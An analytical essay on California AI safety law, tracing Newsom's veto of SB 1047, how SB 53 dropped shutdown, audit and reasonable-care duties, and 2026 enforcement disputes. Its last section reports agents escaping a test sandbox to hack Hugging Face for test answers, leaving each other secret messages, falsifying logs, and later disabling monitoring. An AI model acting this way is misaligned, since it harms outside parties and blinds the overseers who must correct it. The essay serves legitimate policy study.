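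Newsom did not name the shutdown capability or the duty of reasonable care in his veto message. He described the bill as requiring "certain safeguards and policies" and creating a Board of Frontier Models. He did not mention audits or open-weight models, although opponents had spent months raising the issue of open-weight models. His silence does not show that he approved of the bill's substantive duties, because he also called its standards "stringent" without explaining which ones he meant.

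### Large models and the "false sense of security"

Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous, and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security.

He was right about the coverage. SB 1047 would have imposed no duties on a company that spent $5 million training a model on genetic data, even if the model turned out to be very good at designing viruses. The closest the bill came to covering such models was a whistleblower clause, which would have let employees of a large developer report a dangerous model to the state even if it was too small to be a covered model.

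From 2027 the Government Operations Agency would have updated the number of operations in the definition every year, so that it fitted models posing a significant risk. But only the California Legislature could have changed the $100 million cost threshold, which was written into the statute and would have risen with inflation. This was a serious flaw. Tamarack, the imaginary developer, paid $300 million for a run of 2 × 10^26 operations. If the price of cloud computing fell by two thirds, a competitor could repeat that run for $100 million. The law would not have covered the competitor's model, because the cost had to exceed that figure, even though the model might be just as dangerous as Tamarack's.

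These are weak reasons for a veto. Newsom's argument supports adding a rule for small specialized models. If a city inspects only tall buildings for fire hazards, it may miss a dangerous bungalow, but canceling the inspections does not make the bungalow safer. His claim about false security also needs a reason to think that people would relax because of the bill, and he gives none in his veto message.

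In a post on the veto, thezvi doubted that Newsom would have signed a broader bill. That doubt seems justified, because Newsom worried about curtailing innovation, and a lower threshold would have covered the startups that opponents said they were defending.

Newsom wrote that the key question was whether to regulate according to cost and computation or to evaluate a system's "actual risks regardless of these factors". SB 1047 already combined the two approaches. Someone has to test a model to learn its risks, so a law has to determine who must do the testing, and the bill used cost and computation to decide this. Many of its requirements then depended on risk. Security measures had to suit the dangers of the particular model, and the ban on release applied only if the risk was unreasonable.

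He could have made a stronger point about large models that prove harmless. They had lost their exemption in June, so a developer that showed its very large model was safe would still have needed an annual audit.

### Deployment and "basic functions"

Newsom also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He was correct that the bill's coverage did not depend on use. A developer's duties began before training, when a model has no users. A few provisions concerned the setting, such as one requiring a developer to take account of critical infrastructure when shutting a model down.

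SB 1047 addressed harms that do not depend on a model being deployed in a high-risk environment. Someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask an ordinary chatbot, or download a model's weights and ask in private. Thezvi argued on these grounds that rules about use cannot prevent catastrophes, since people who have a capable general model will use it however they like. The setting does matter for other harms. A model that ranks job applicants can discriminate, and one that helps a hospital set drug doses can kill a patient, while the same model suggesting recipes is fairly harmless.

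This part of the message was close to what NetChoice and Andreessen Horowitz had requested, but they might not have liked the result if they had got it. Thezvi and Dean Ball, who had disagreed about SB 1047, both warned that regulating uses would be worse for small companies, because every business that deploys a model would have to do paperwork.

Newsom's complaint that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" fits the text less well. A shoe shop that used Tamarack's model to sort its email would have had no duties under the bill. Tamarack would have needed its safety protocol, audit and shutdown capability whether or not the shop used the model. If the shop used its own copy of the model, Tamarack would not have had to send the attorney general another initial compliance statement for that copy.

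The complaint still applies to a developer that used a covered model only for basic tasks, such as sorting email, because the developer would have owed the full set of duties. But few companies would spend over $100 million training a model for such limited use.

### The "empirical trajectory analysis"

Newsom wrote that Californians should not have to settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He did not define the phrase, but presumably he meant a study of how quickly models are gaining dangerous abilities, with rules based on the findings.

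The bill contained no such study, and its threshold of 10^26 operations matched one in Biden's executive order. But the test records, yearly reviews and incident reports it required would have supplied much of the data for a study. The agency would have had to consider how much computing power had gone into models identified as likely to cause critical harm. The veto meant California would not receive this information.

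Newsom praised the U.S. AI Safety Institute for developing evidence-based guidance but did not mention that SB 1047 also drew on the institute's guidance.

Newsom then agreed with much of the bill's purpose. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that "safety protocols must be adopted", and that there should be clear and enforceable consequences for "bad actors". SB 1047 would have required safety protocols and made them enforceable, so it is hard to tell from these statements what he wanted instead. The answer may depend on whom he meant by "bad actors". He could have meant criminals who misuse models, which would again put him close to the opponents who wanted to regulate misuse, or careless developers, whom SB 1047 would have covered.

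### The threshold Newsom later signed

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The company with the $5 million virus model is outside that law as well. SB 53 dropped the training-cost test, which removed the problem of falling computing prices. But its main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, and revenue is an even weaker indicator of whether a model is dangerous than training cost.

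SB 53's coverage is hard to reconcile with the main argument of Newsom's veto message. If a law limited to large models gives the public a false sense of security, so should SB 53, which is limited to large models from rich companies. The best defense of Newsom is that SB 53 requires much less of developers. A crude threshold does less damage when the companies it covers mainly have to publish documents than when they face a ban on release and an annual audit. That defense is reasonable, but it concerns the burden of SB 1047's duties, and in 2024 Newsom objected mostly to the bill's coverage.

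### Political explanations

Many supporters of the bill did not believe Newsom's veto message. Thezvi suggested that he was motivated by worry about the effect on industry, successful lobbying, and his presidential ambitions. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Thezvi quoted, wrote that Newsom was "in the pocket of lobbyists".

The evidence for these explanations varies a good deal. The veto message supports the explanation that Newsom was worried about industry. He opens it by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warns twice about holding back innovation. Weeks before the veto, according to thezvi, he had spoken of the bill's possible "chilling effect".

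Newsom was under pressure. OpenAI copied him on its letter to Wiener, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, NetChoice's coalition and the eight members of Congress all wrote to him directly. Lofgren's letter to Wiener supported rules "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and the veto message uses the same words about federal guidance. This suggests that Newsom's office had read the letters closely, although the phrase is fairly ordinary and the match may be a coincidence. Newsom also picked Li, an opponent of the bill, as one of the experts who would advise him on what to do next.

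All this makes it likely that the opponents influenced the governor, but it does not establish that he acted for their benefit rather than because they persuaded him. He wrote that he had signed over a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days, and Wiener had complained in August that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 were also fighting other AI bills that session.

The claim about presidential ambitions has the least evidence. Thezvi offered no document or witness for it, and if Gandhi's poll was even roughly right, signing the bill would have been popular with California voters. A candidate might care more about donors than voters, but that is also a guess.

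## How SB 53 kept disclosure and dropped the safety duties, October 2024 to September 2025

The experts Newsom appointed after the veto formed the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley. The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on June 17, 2025. Three weeks later, Wiener rewrote SB 53 based on it.

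### What the working group recommended

The group did not endorse any bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the report at length in July and drew several recommendations from it, including that developers should disclose the risks of their models, what they do about those risks, and how the two are connected. The group compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and lung cancer.

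The group did not think disclosure was enough, because a developer can disclose only what it knows. It considered outside assessment "essential" because thousands of outsiders could look for problems, with more varied backgrounds than a company's own staff and no commercial ties to the developer.

It also proposed requiring developers to report serious incidents to the government and allowing users to do the same. It noted that an employee who sees the company release a model in breach of its own safety policy may have nothing illegal to report, and suggested that legislators consider extending whistleblower protections to good-faith reports of such risks.

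The group thought computing thresholds, if legislators used them at all, might work best as an easy first filter for deciding which companies a law should cover. It advised against thresholds based on company size, since small companies can build risky models and a large company may only be experimenting with AI.

None of the passages that the committee or the bill's sponsors quoted proposes a shutdown requirement or a new duty of care. The group did say that disclosure might reduce liability, since a company that could show it followed best practices might face less legal risk than under "purely reactive litigation".

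Newsom had asked for empirical evidence in his veto message, and the report included some. A press release on the California State Senate website quotes the report's finding that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown even since the March 2025 draft. The group cited a Google document reporting that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks. It also cited OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. This evidence came from the companies' own tests, which they had published voluntarily.

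### From a whistleblower bill to a safety bill

SB 53 started as a much smaller bill, dealing with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and startups, when the Senate passed it 37 to 0 on May 28. The policy-tracking firm MultiState, in *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, suggested that the working group's report "perhaps gave the green light" for Wiener to add safety provisions.

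On July 8, 2025, Wiener added requirements for large developers to SB 53. They would have to write, implement and publish a safety and security protocol, the name SB 1047 had used for its own required plan. They would also have to publish a report on each new model and tell the attorney general about serious incidents. From the start, SB 53 left out SB 1047's main safety duties, which were the shutdown duty, the duty of reasonable care and the ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk. The later negotiations were about how much developers had to disclose and who would check it.

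On July 16, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection strengthened the bill with Wiener's agreement. Developers would have to publish the thresholds at which they considered a model dangerous and report whether a new model had reached them. The protocol would also have to state "whether the large developer has the ability to promptly shut down copies" of models it owned and controlled. The committee limited this requirement to models the developer controlled because nobody can shut down every copy of an open-weight model.

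The committee presented its amendments as drawing on the working group's report, and quoted the report to support thresholds, incident summaries and audits, but not the shutdown disclosure.

The same amendments required yearly independent audits from 2030. Auditors would have checked whether a developer had substantially complied with its protocol and listed any passages too unclear to judge compliance. The committee compared letting developers assess themselves to letting students grade their own exams. It chose 2030 because commenters on the working group's draft had warned that AI auditing was still immature.

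### When the shutdown disclosure disappeared

The July 17 text of SB 53 still included the audits, according to the summary in the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), prepared for an August 20 hearing. LegiScan's record of the bill shows that the committee passed it with amendments on August 29 and that the amendments appeared in the September 2 text. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a floor analysis of that version, still lists the shutdown disclosure but not the audits.

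The floor analysis is imperfect evidence, because its writer copied much of it from older documents. Its summary includes a duty on computing clusters that is missing from its list of the bill's provisions. But the writer updated the passage on shutdown, changing a revenue figure just before it and removing the item on audits at the end, so the shutdown disclosure was probably still in the bill on September 2.

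The shutdown disclosure was gone three days later, when Wiener amended the bill again on the Assembly floor. Nobody seems to have explained why. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 13 ways the bill had narrowed since July, but did not include the disclosure's removal. CalMatters' transcript of the committee's September 11 hearing does not mention it either. Wiener told the hearing that he had worked intensively with "stakeholders including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode, one of the sponsors, said the last amendments resulted from negotiations with the governor's administration and others.

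In the July text, the shutdown disclosure was part of a long clause on responding to incidents, which also required developers to say whom they would notify and how quickly. The September 5 text replaced the whole clause with a requirement to describe their approach to "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". The drafters also cut the notification details, so they may have been shortening the bill rather than objecting to the shutdown question. But brevity is a poor reason for dropping that question, since a developer could have answered it in one sentence.

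### The other September cuts

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed the narrowing to "opposition concerns". Besides removing the audits, Wiener made these changes:

- He raised the revenue threshold for the full set of duties from $100 million to $500 million.
- He took away the attorney general's power to update the bill's coverage by regulation. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.
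- He limited the main duties to models above the computing threshold. In July, they had applied to all of a large developer's foundation models.
- He narrowed several definitions, including the incidents that developers must report.
- He excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections, so outside testers lost them.
- He made developers' risk assessments of models they use internally confidential. In July, developers would have had to publish them.
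- He excused false statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.
- He barred cities and counties from adopting their own rules on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk.
- He reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Penalties changed in a more mixed way than these figures show. The July amendments had reserved the $10 million maximum for a developer that knowingly broke the law more than once in a way that endangered lives or risked a catastrophe. A first violation of that kind carried a penalty of up to $1 million. A developer that unknowingly published a document late faced at most $10,000, and nothing if it corrected a first violation within 30 days of a warning.

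The final text abolished these tiers. Under it, courts set the penalty according to severity, up to $1 million per violation, with no grace period. The change greatly benefited the worst repeat offenders but raised the theoretical maximum for a company with a late document. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups called a $1 million fine for a paperwork error excessive. New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill then awaiting the governor's decision, allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

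One amendment made the bill stricter. The July text required developers to "write, implement" and publish their protocol, and by September 2 the bill also required them to "comply with" it. Wiener added this explicit duty even though the chamber had argued in July that a developer should not have to keep using a particular safeguard just because its published protocol mentioned it.

He also added some duties for smaller frontier developers, which had none under the July text. Even so, the California Legislature's floor analysis called the September 5 approach "extremely light-touch", while earlier analyses had called it "light-touch". The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 on September 12, and Newsom signed it on September 29.

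### What the law requires

The final text renamed the safety and security protocol a frontier AI framework. According to AGORA's copy of the law, a large frontier developer must describe how it approaches ten topics:

1. using national standards, international standards and industry best practices
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing for them
3. reducing the risks it finds
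4. reviewing the risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
5. using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure that staff carry all this out
10. managing risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

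The law sets no standard for how well a developer must do any of these things. A company could cover the fifth topic by writing that it uses outside assessors only when its own staff see a need. The final law also dropped the July text's requirement that developers describe their protocols "in specific detail".

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

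All frontier developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer can leave out any assessment of whether the model is dangerous and include only the company's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

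Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results of those assessments, and the involvement of outside evaluators. They can put this in the "system card" that many companies already publish with a new model. The July version would also have required a developer to explain its decision to release the model and the limits of its tests.

Some risks arise before release, for example if a company lets an unreleased model write its security software. Large developers must therefore send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule. The office must keep them confidential, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

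Frontier developers of any size must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The law sets penalties only for large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its short report breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53 itself.

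The table compares these duties with those in the final text of SB 1047.

| SB 1047 | SB 53 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Be able to shut down a model, from before training | No such duty, and no duty to disclose the ability | Dropped |
| Cluster operators must be able to cut off large customers | None | Dropped |
| Take reasonable care over safeguards and other measures | None | Dropped |
| Do not use or release a model with an unreasonable risk | Describe how the company reviews risks before release | Dropped, with disclosure instead |
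| Make harms traceable to the model, as far as reasonably possible | None | Dropped |
| Yearly independent audit from 2026 | Describe any use of outside assessors | Dropped, with disclosure instead |
| Reasonable protection against theft and tampering | Describe protection of unreleased weights | Weakened |
| Assess every model before use or release | Describe how the company assesses models, and summarize the assessments | Weakened |
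| Detailed protocol before training, clear enough for outsiders to check | Framework on ten topics, with no set level of detail | Weakened |
| Follow the protocol | Comply with the framework | Kept |
| Publish the protocol, with redactions | Publish the framework, with redactions | Kept |
| Yearly compliance statement signed by a senior officer | No false statements about compliance | Weakened |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Weakened |
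| Protect whistleblowers among employees | Protect employees who work on serious risks | Weakened |
| No equivalent | Report on each model; confidential summaries on internal use | New |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls the law "a pared-down successor" to SB 1047. As the table shows, Wiener fairly consistently removed SB 1047's minimum standards for developers' conduct. In their place, SB 53 either requires developers to describe their conduct or has no rule.

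### A strict framework and a vague one

The duty to comply with a framework can restore some of the dropped safety duties, depending on what the developer writes in it. Suppose that Tamarack, the developer with the $300 million model, and a rival, Juniper, each now have more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

In its framework, Tamarack promises that it can stop every copy of its model on its own servers within one hour and will test this every three months. Juniper promises in its framework to "maintain response measures appropriate to the risk". In March, engineers at both companies discover that the stop command does not reach a third of their servers. Both companies are busy with a product launch and leave the problem until autumn.

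Tamarack has broken the law. The attorney general can seek a fine even if no harm has occurred, and only has to compare the company's written promise with the facts. This is stricter than SB 1047's shutdown duty, which would have required only a "prompt" shutdown, because Tamarack promised to shut down within one hour. Under SB 1047, the attorney general also could have sought only a court order, not a fine, unless there was harm or an imminent threat.

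Juniper has probably done nothing illegal. It would argue that its measures were appropriate because no one had attacked its systems, and the attorney general would have to prove otherwise. Juniper would have broken the law only if it had told customers or the state that its shutdown system worked everywhere, because that would be a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

The law turns a developer's safety promises into substantive duties, but the developer decides which promises to make. It also discourages precise wording, so a lawyer advising Tamarack would have good reason to suggest replacing "within one hour" with "as quickly as practicable". The audits planned for 2030 would have discouraged such vagueness, because the auditor would have had to list unclear passages.

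The attorney general might still argue that a very thin framework is not a "compliant document". That argument would be strong if Juniper had left out one of the ten topics, but weaker if it had covered each in a bland paragraph, because the law requires a company to describe only how it "approaches" them.

Tamarack could also delete the one-hour limit the day before a launch. SB 53 would give it up to 30 days to publish the change with a justification, and sets no standard for how good the justification must be. SB 1047 allowed the same 30 days, but a court could have asked whether the change was consistent with reasonable care.

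A $1 million fine is small for companies of this size. Breaking a promise and paying the fine might well be cheaper than delaying a major product by a week to keep it. The better reason to comply is probably that a public lawsuit would embarrass the company in front of customers and investors.

The duty still has some value. Before SB 53, a developer could abandon a voluntary safety policy without breaking this kind of law. Now it must at least announce the change and give reasons, so its competitors, employees and critics can respond.

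### Ordinary negligence law still applies

SB 53 leaves in place the duty of ordinary care that developers already owe under Civil Code section 1714. Its duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws, and it does not limit anyone's existing rights or remedies. A developer therefore cannot defend itself against a negligence suit merely by showing that it complied with SB 53, and it may still be negligent if the framework it followed was careless.

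The legislature also included a finding that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Unlike SB 1047's similar duty of reasonable care, the finding only explains why legislators passed the law, so the attorney general cannot fine a company for falling short of that standard.

Suppose Tamarack promises in its published framework that outside chemists will test each model, then skips the test for one model to save time. A terrorist uses that model to make a nerve agent that kills 60 people. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for the broken promise. The victims' families could sue for negligence and use the framework to show that Tamarack knew about the danger and had identified a precaution. They would still have to prove that the test would have made a difference.

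SB 53 makes such a lawsuit somewhat easier by putting more documents in public view. But under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sought damages as well as penalties, and the court would have had a list of factors for judging the developer's care. SB 53 provides for neither. It also gives the attorney general no express power to ask a court to order a developer to fix a dangerous model before anyone gets hurt.

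### Why the safety duties went

Expert advice explains the contents of the July bill well. Wiener added the safety provisions three weeks after the working group published its report, and most of them match its recommendations. The report also gave him a good political argument for the bill, because Newsom had commissioned it.

The working group's advice does not explain the September cuts. Wiener removed the audits even though the group had called third-party assessment essential. He also raised the revenue threshold fivefold, although the group had advised against thresholds based on company size. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out this second conflict and quoted the group's example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a powerful model despite being small.

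The need for Newsom's signature probably mattered more by then. He had already vetoed one bill, and Wiener and Billen both said publicly that his administration had taken part in the final negotiations. This is the most direct evidence for any of the explanations. But neither man said which changes the governor's staff had requested, so we can't conclude that Newsom objected to the shutdown disclosure or the audits in particular. Wiener may also have left the old safety duties out in July to secure Newsom's signature, although he did not give that as his reason.

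Industry groups also got much of what they requested. In July, the chamber and its allies had objected to the attorney general's rulemaking power, the level of detail in the protocols, the inclusion of contractors as whistleblowers and the broad definition of catastrophic risk. Wiener changed all of these in September. The groups did not get a 60-day period to correct violations, a narrower focus on risky models regardless of company size, or a clear statement that developers are not responsible for models that others have substantially modified. They thanked Wiener for his work but still opposed the bill unless he amended it further.

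The amendments match their requests too closely to be a coincidence, though some of the requests were reasonable. For example, the July definition of catastrophic risk covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", under which a long series of small frauds might have counted as a catastrophe. Chamber of Progress was less careful in its criticism, attacking a $100 million computing-cost threshold that was in SB 1047 but not in SB 53.

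Individual AI companies were mostly quiet at this stage. When the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked why the large platforms had not taken a position, Wiener replied that he couldn't speak for them. Anthropic was the exception, and in its letter of support it praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It argued that without a law, competition might push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs.

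Anthropic had some influence on SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill's $100 million revenue threshold matched one in a transparency proposal Anthropic had published on July 7, 2025. The law also resembles Anthropic's 2024 proposal for SB 1047, but it leaves out the added liability a developer would have faced after a catastrophe if its safety protocol was poor.

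Anthropic's support probably did not cause the September cuts. The company is missing from the list of supporters in the Senate Rules Committee's floor analysis, which staff checked on September 9. It appears in the Assembly committee's analysis two days later, after Wiener had made the cuts. Anthropic may have discussed them with him privately, but the public documents don't show this.

The threat of federal preemption is the weakest explanation. In the summer of 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate voted it down 99 to 1 in July, according to TechCrunch's *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports*. Wiener made his largest cuts to the bill two months later, after the immediate threat had passed. A broad moratorium would also have blocked a disclosure law as well as a shutdown law, so weakening the bill would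 not have protected it. Wiener did try to make SB 53 compatible with a possible federal law. The bill lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with equivalent federal incident-reporting rules.

The working group's report therefore best explains the first stage, because it gave Wiener the basis for a transparency bill that Newsom could hardly reject in principle. Bargaining with the governor's staff and industry best explains the second, in which the bill lost much of the outside checking the report had recommended.

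### Whether disclosure was the right place to start

Supporters of starting with disclosure can point to how little anyone knew about which precautions work. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review with contributions from nearly 100 experts, warned that precautions based on thin evidence may prove useless, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted this warning. A disclosure law produces some of the missing evidence without requiring legislators to choose the precautions. If five developers publish their thresholds for biological weapons and one is far looser than the rest, legislators could use that information in a later law.

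Disclosure might also improve safety by itself. The working group hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies adopt better practices because everyone can see who has fallen behind. This seems plausible for companies that sell to banks and hospitals, which employ people to read such documents, but less so for a company whose chatbot has millions of casual users. The working group also expected disclosure to have this effect when combined with outside verification, which SB 53 does not require.

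SB 53's low cost is another point in its favor. The state's Department of Justice estimated that an earlier version of the bill would require eight staff and about $2 million a year. A regulator would have needed scarce, expensive experts to judge whether a developer's biological testing was adequate. Most large developers already published safety policies, so the law required little extra work from them. Its benefits are limited for the same reason, since it mainly stops companies from quietly abandoning what they were already doing.

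Critics can reply that disclosure does not prevent anything. Dixon asked Wiener whether people with bad intentions would care about following the law. Wiener answered that developers can design their models to be harder to misuse. He was right, but SB 53 does not require such safeguards. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care over them.

The law also depends heavily on what developers choose to investigate. A company must summarize the risk assessments it carries out under its framework, but if the framework describes only shallow testing, the summaries will be accurate and reassuring but nearly useless. The comparison with tobacco does not hold here, because tobacco companies had damaging research that a disclosure law might have forced them to release, while an AI developer can avoid producing any by testing less thoroughly. Audits would not have solved this completely,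 because the 2030 auditors would have checked whether developers followed the protocol and whether it was clear, not whether it was good.

Learning from experience works best when early mistakes are small. Aviation became safer partly because investigators studied each crash and regulators changed the rules. But if the first serious mistake with an AI model could kill thousands of people, a state that waits for it before acting will be too late to prevent those deaths. The strength of this objection depends on how soon one expects models to become that dangerous, and the working group's own evidence suggested that it could happen sooner than previously thought.

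SB 53 sets no timetable for moving from disclosure to safety duties and names no event that would trigger the move. From 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers, but the law does not require it to consider whether those developers should have to do more. The legislature found that "additional legislation may be needed" for smaller companies and models behind the frontier, but made no such finding about the largest developers. Any return to the duties in SB 1047 would require a new bill and the governor's signature.

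## SB 53 in force: the incidents and disputes of 2026

From January 1, 2026, large developers had to publish a frontier AI framework and a report on each new model. In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, written for this purpose, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). Until then it may have relied on its older Preparedness Framework, which it still calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In the new framework, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, it would place the model in one of three tiers, each with its own safeguards.

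The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their models approached certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 allows a company to remove such a commitment from its framework as long as it publishes the change with a justification.

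It was also hard to tell whether companies were following their frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law had no systematic way to verify compliance. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to the law, was more hopeful, describing SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while empowering government bodies to check the results. The first description fits the law's text better, because the state receives incident reports and confidential risk summaries but no inspector or auditor is assigned to check them.

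At an August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### The Hugging Face breach

The hearing concerned a July attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and other AI tools. OpenAI had been measuring how good its models were at hacking. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, because a test shows little about a model's hacking ability if the model refuses to attack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released.

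The agents, copies of a model working on their own, were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers, apparently to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, which drew on a report by METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI had allowed to investigate. The agents had also left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

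The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16. OpenAI has said it realized it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. Nobody reported any injuries. Soon after the disclosure, it was unclear whether the models had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners.

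On August 3, Iowa's attorney general announced that she was leading a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from OpenAI. A week later, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told the Assembly hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later added that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

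### Three definitions of a reportable incident

SB 53 requires a developer to report losing control of a model only if the loss of control kills or injures someone. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 draft had also counted "damage to rights in money or property", and by September Wiener had limited several kinds of incident to those that caused actual harm. Under SB 1047, the test was whether an event increased the risk of a catastrophe.

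| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53, enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A model acts on its own without a user's request, or safety controls fail critically | Causes death, injury or damage to money or property rights | Causes death or injury |
| Model weights | Theft, escape or unauthorized access | Any unauthorized access, change or theft | The same, if it causes death or injury |
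| Deceiving the developer | No separate category | A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this | The same, if it also shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| Condition for every category | Must demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm | None | None |
| Deadline | 72 hours, to the attorney general | 15 days, to the attorney general | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services |

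All the versions of SB 53 also covered harm from a catastrophe that had already happened, which is not relevant here.

The July 2025 draft would have covered the Hugging Face case most easily. Hugging Face had to investigate a break-in and secure its systems, and the draft set no minimum amount of damage, so a few thousand dollars of losses might have been enough. OpenAI could have argued that the cost of responding to an attack is not damage to a property right, but it would have had trouble making the same argument about a stranger breaking into a private database.

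SB 1047 would probably have covered the case too. OpenAI had told its models to hack, but only inside the test, and the controls meant to keep them there had failed. It is harder to say whether the incident demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, such as a $500 million attack on a power grid. OpenAI might have argued that its models broke in only to get the answers to a test. The state could have answered that hundreds of agents able to break into another company without their developer noticing might do the same to an electricity company. The state's argument seems stronger, although a court might have wanted evidence about the particular models.

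The 72 hours would have started when OpenAI learned of the incident or of facts that gave it reason to believe one had occurred. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If that activity was serious enough to count as an incident, OpenAI would have had to report it to the state weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

Under the enacted text, the loss of control was clearly not reportable, because it physically hurt nobody. KQED also argued that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is narrower than that. It applies only to the category on deceiving the developer, and only to tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion would not cover the agents' falsification of their logs.

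One can therefore reasonably argue that the case was reportable even under the enacted law. That depends on whether the deception showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", meaning a greater risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. Snow did not address this in his reported statement. METR and Redwood published their findings in late August, after he testified, so he may not have known about the falsified logs.

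A later case came closer to the deception category. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The agents were apparently doing ordinary work, not taking a test of deception. The public cannot find out whether OpenAI reported this to the state, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor anonymized summaries each year. Even under a stricter definition, the public might not have learned about Hugging Face any sooner.

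### What SB 1047 might have changed

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He was probably right, but that does not mean the bill would have prevented the attack.

Most of SB 1047's duties began before training, so they would have applied to the unreleased model as well as to GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming both exceeded its thresholds for computation and cost.

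The cybersecurity duty would have helped less than its name suggests, because it was mainly meant to stop people from stealing or misusing a model, and in this case the model itself was the intruder. The attorney general would have relied more on the protocol and the duty of reasonable care. A careful protocol for a hacking test with the filters off would have specified how to isolate the models, who would watch them, and what would make the company stop the test. Bonta alleges in his complaint that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. If he can prove that, a court might well have found that OpenAI had not taken reasonable care.

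But no one knows what OpenAI would have written in its protocol, or whether its staff would have followed it in July. OpenAI also said that the models had exploited a previously unknown flaw in its systems. A reasonably careful developer can miss such a flaw, but it should still notice when several hundred agents escape its systems.

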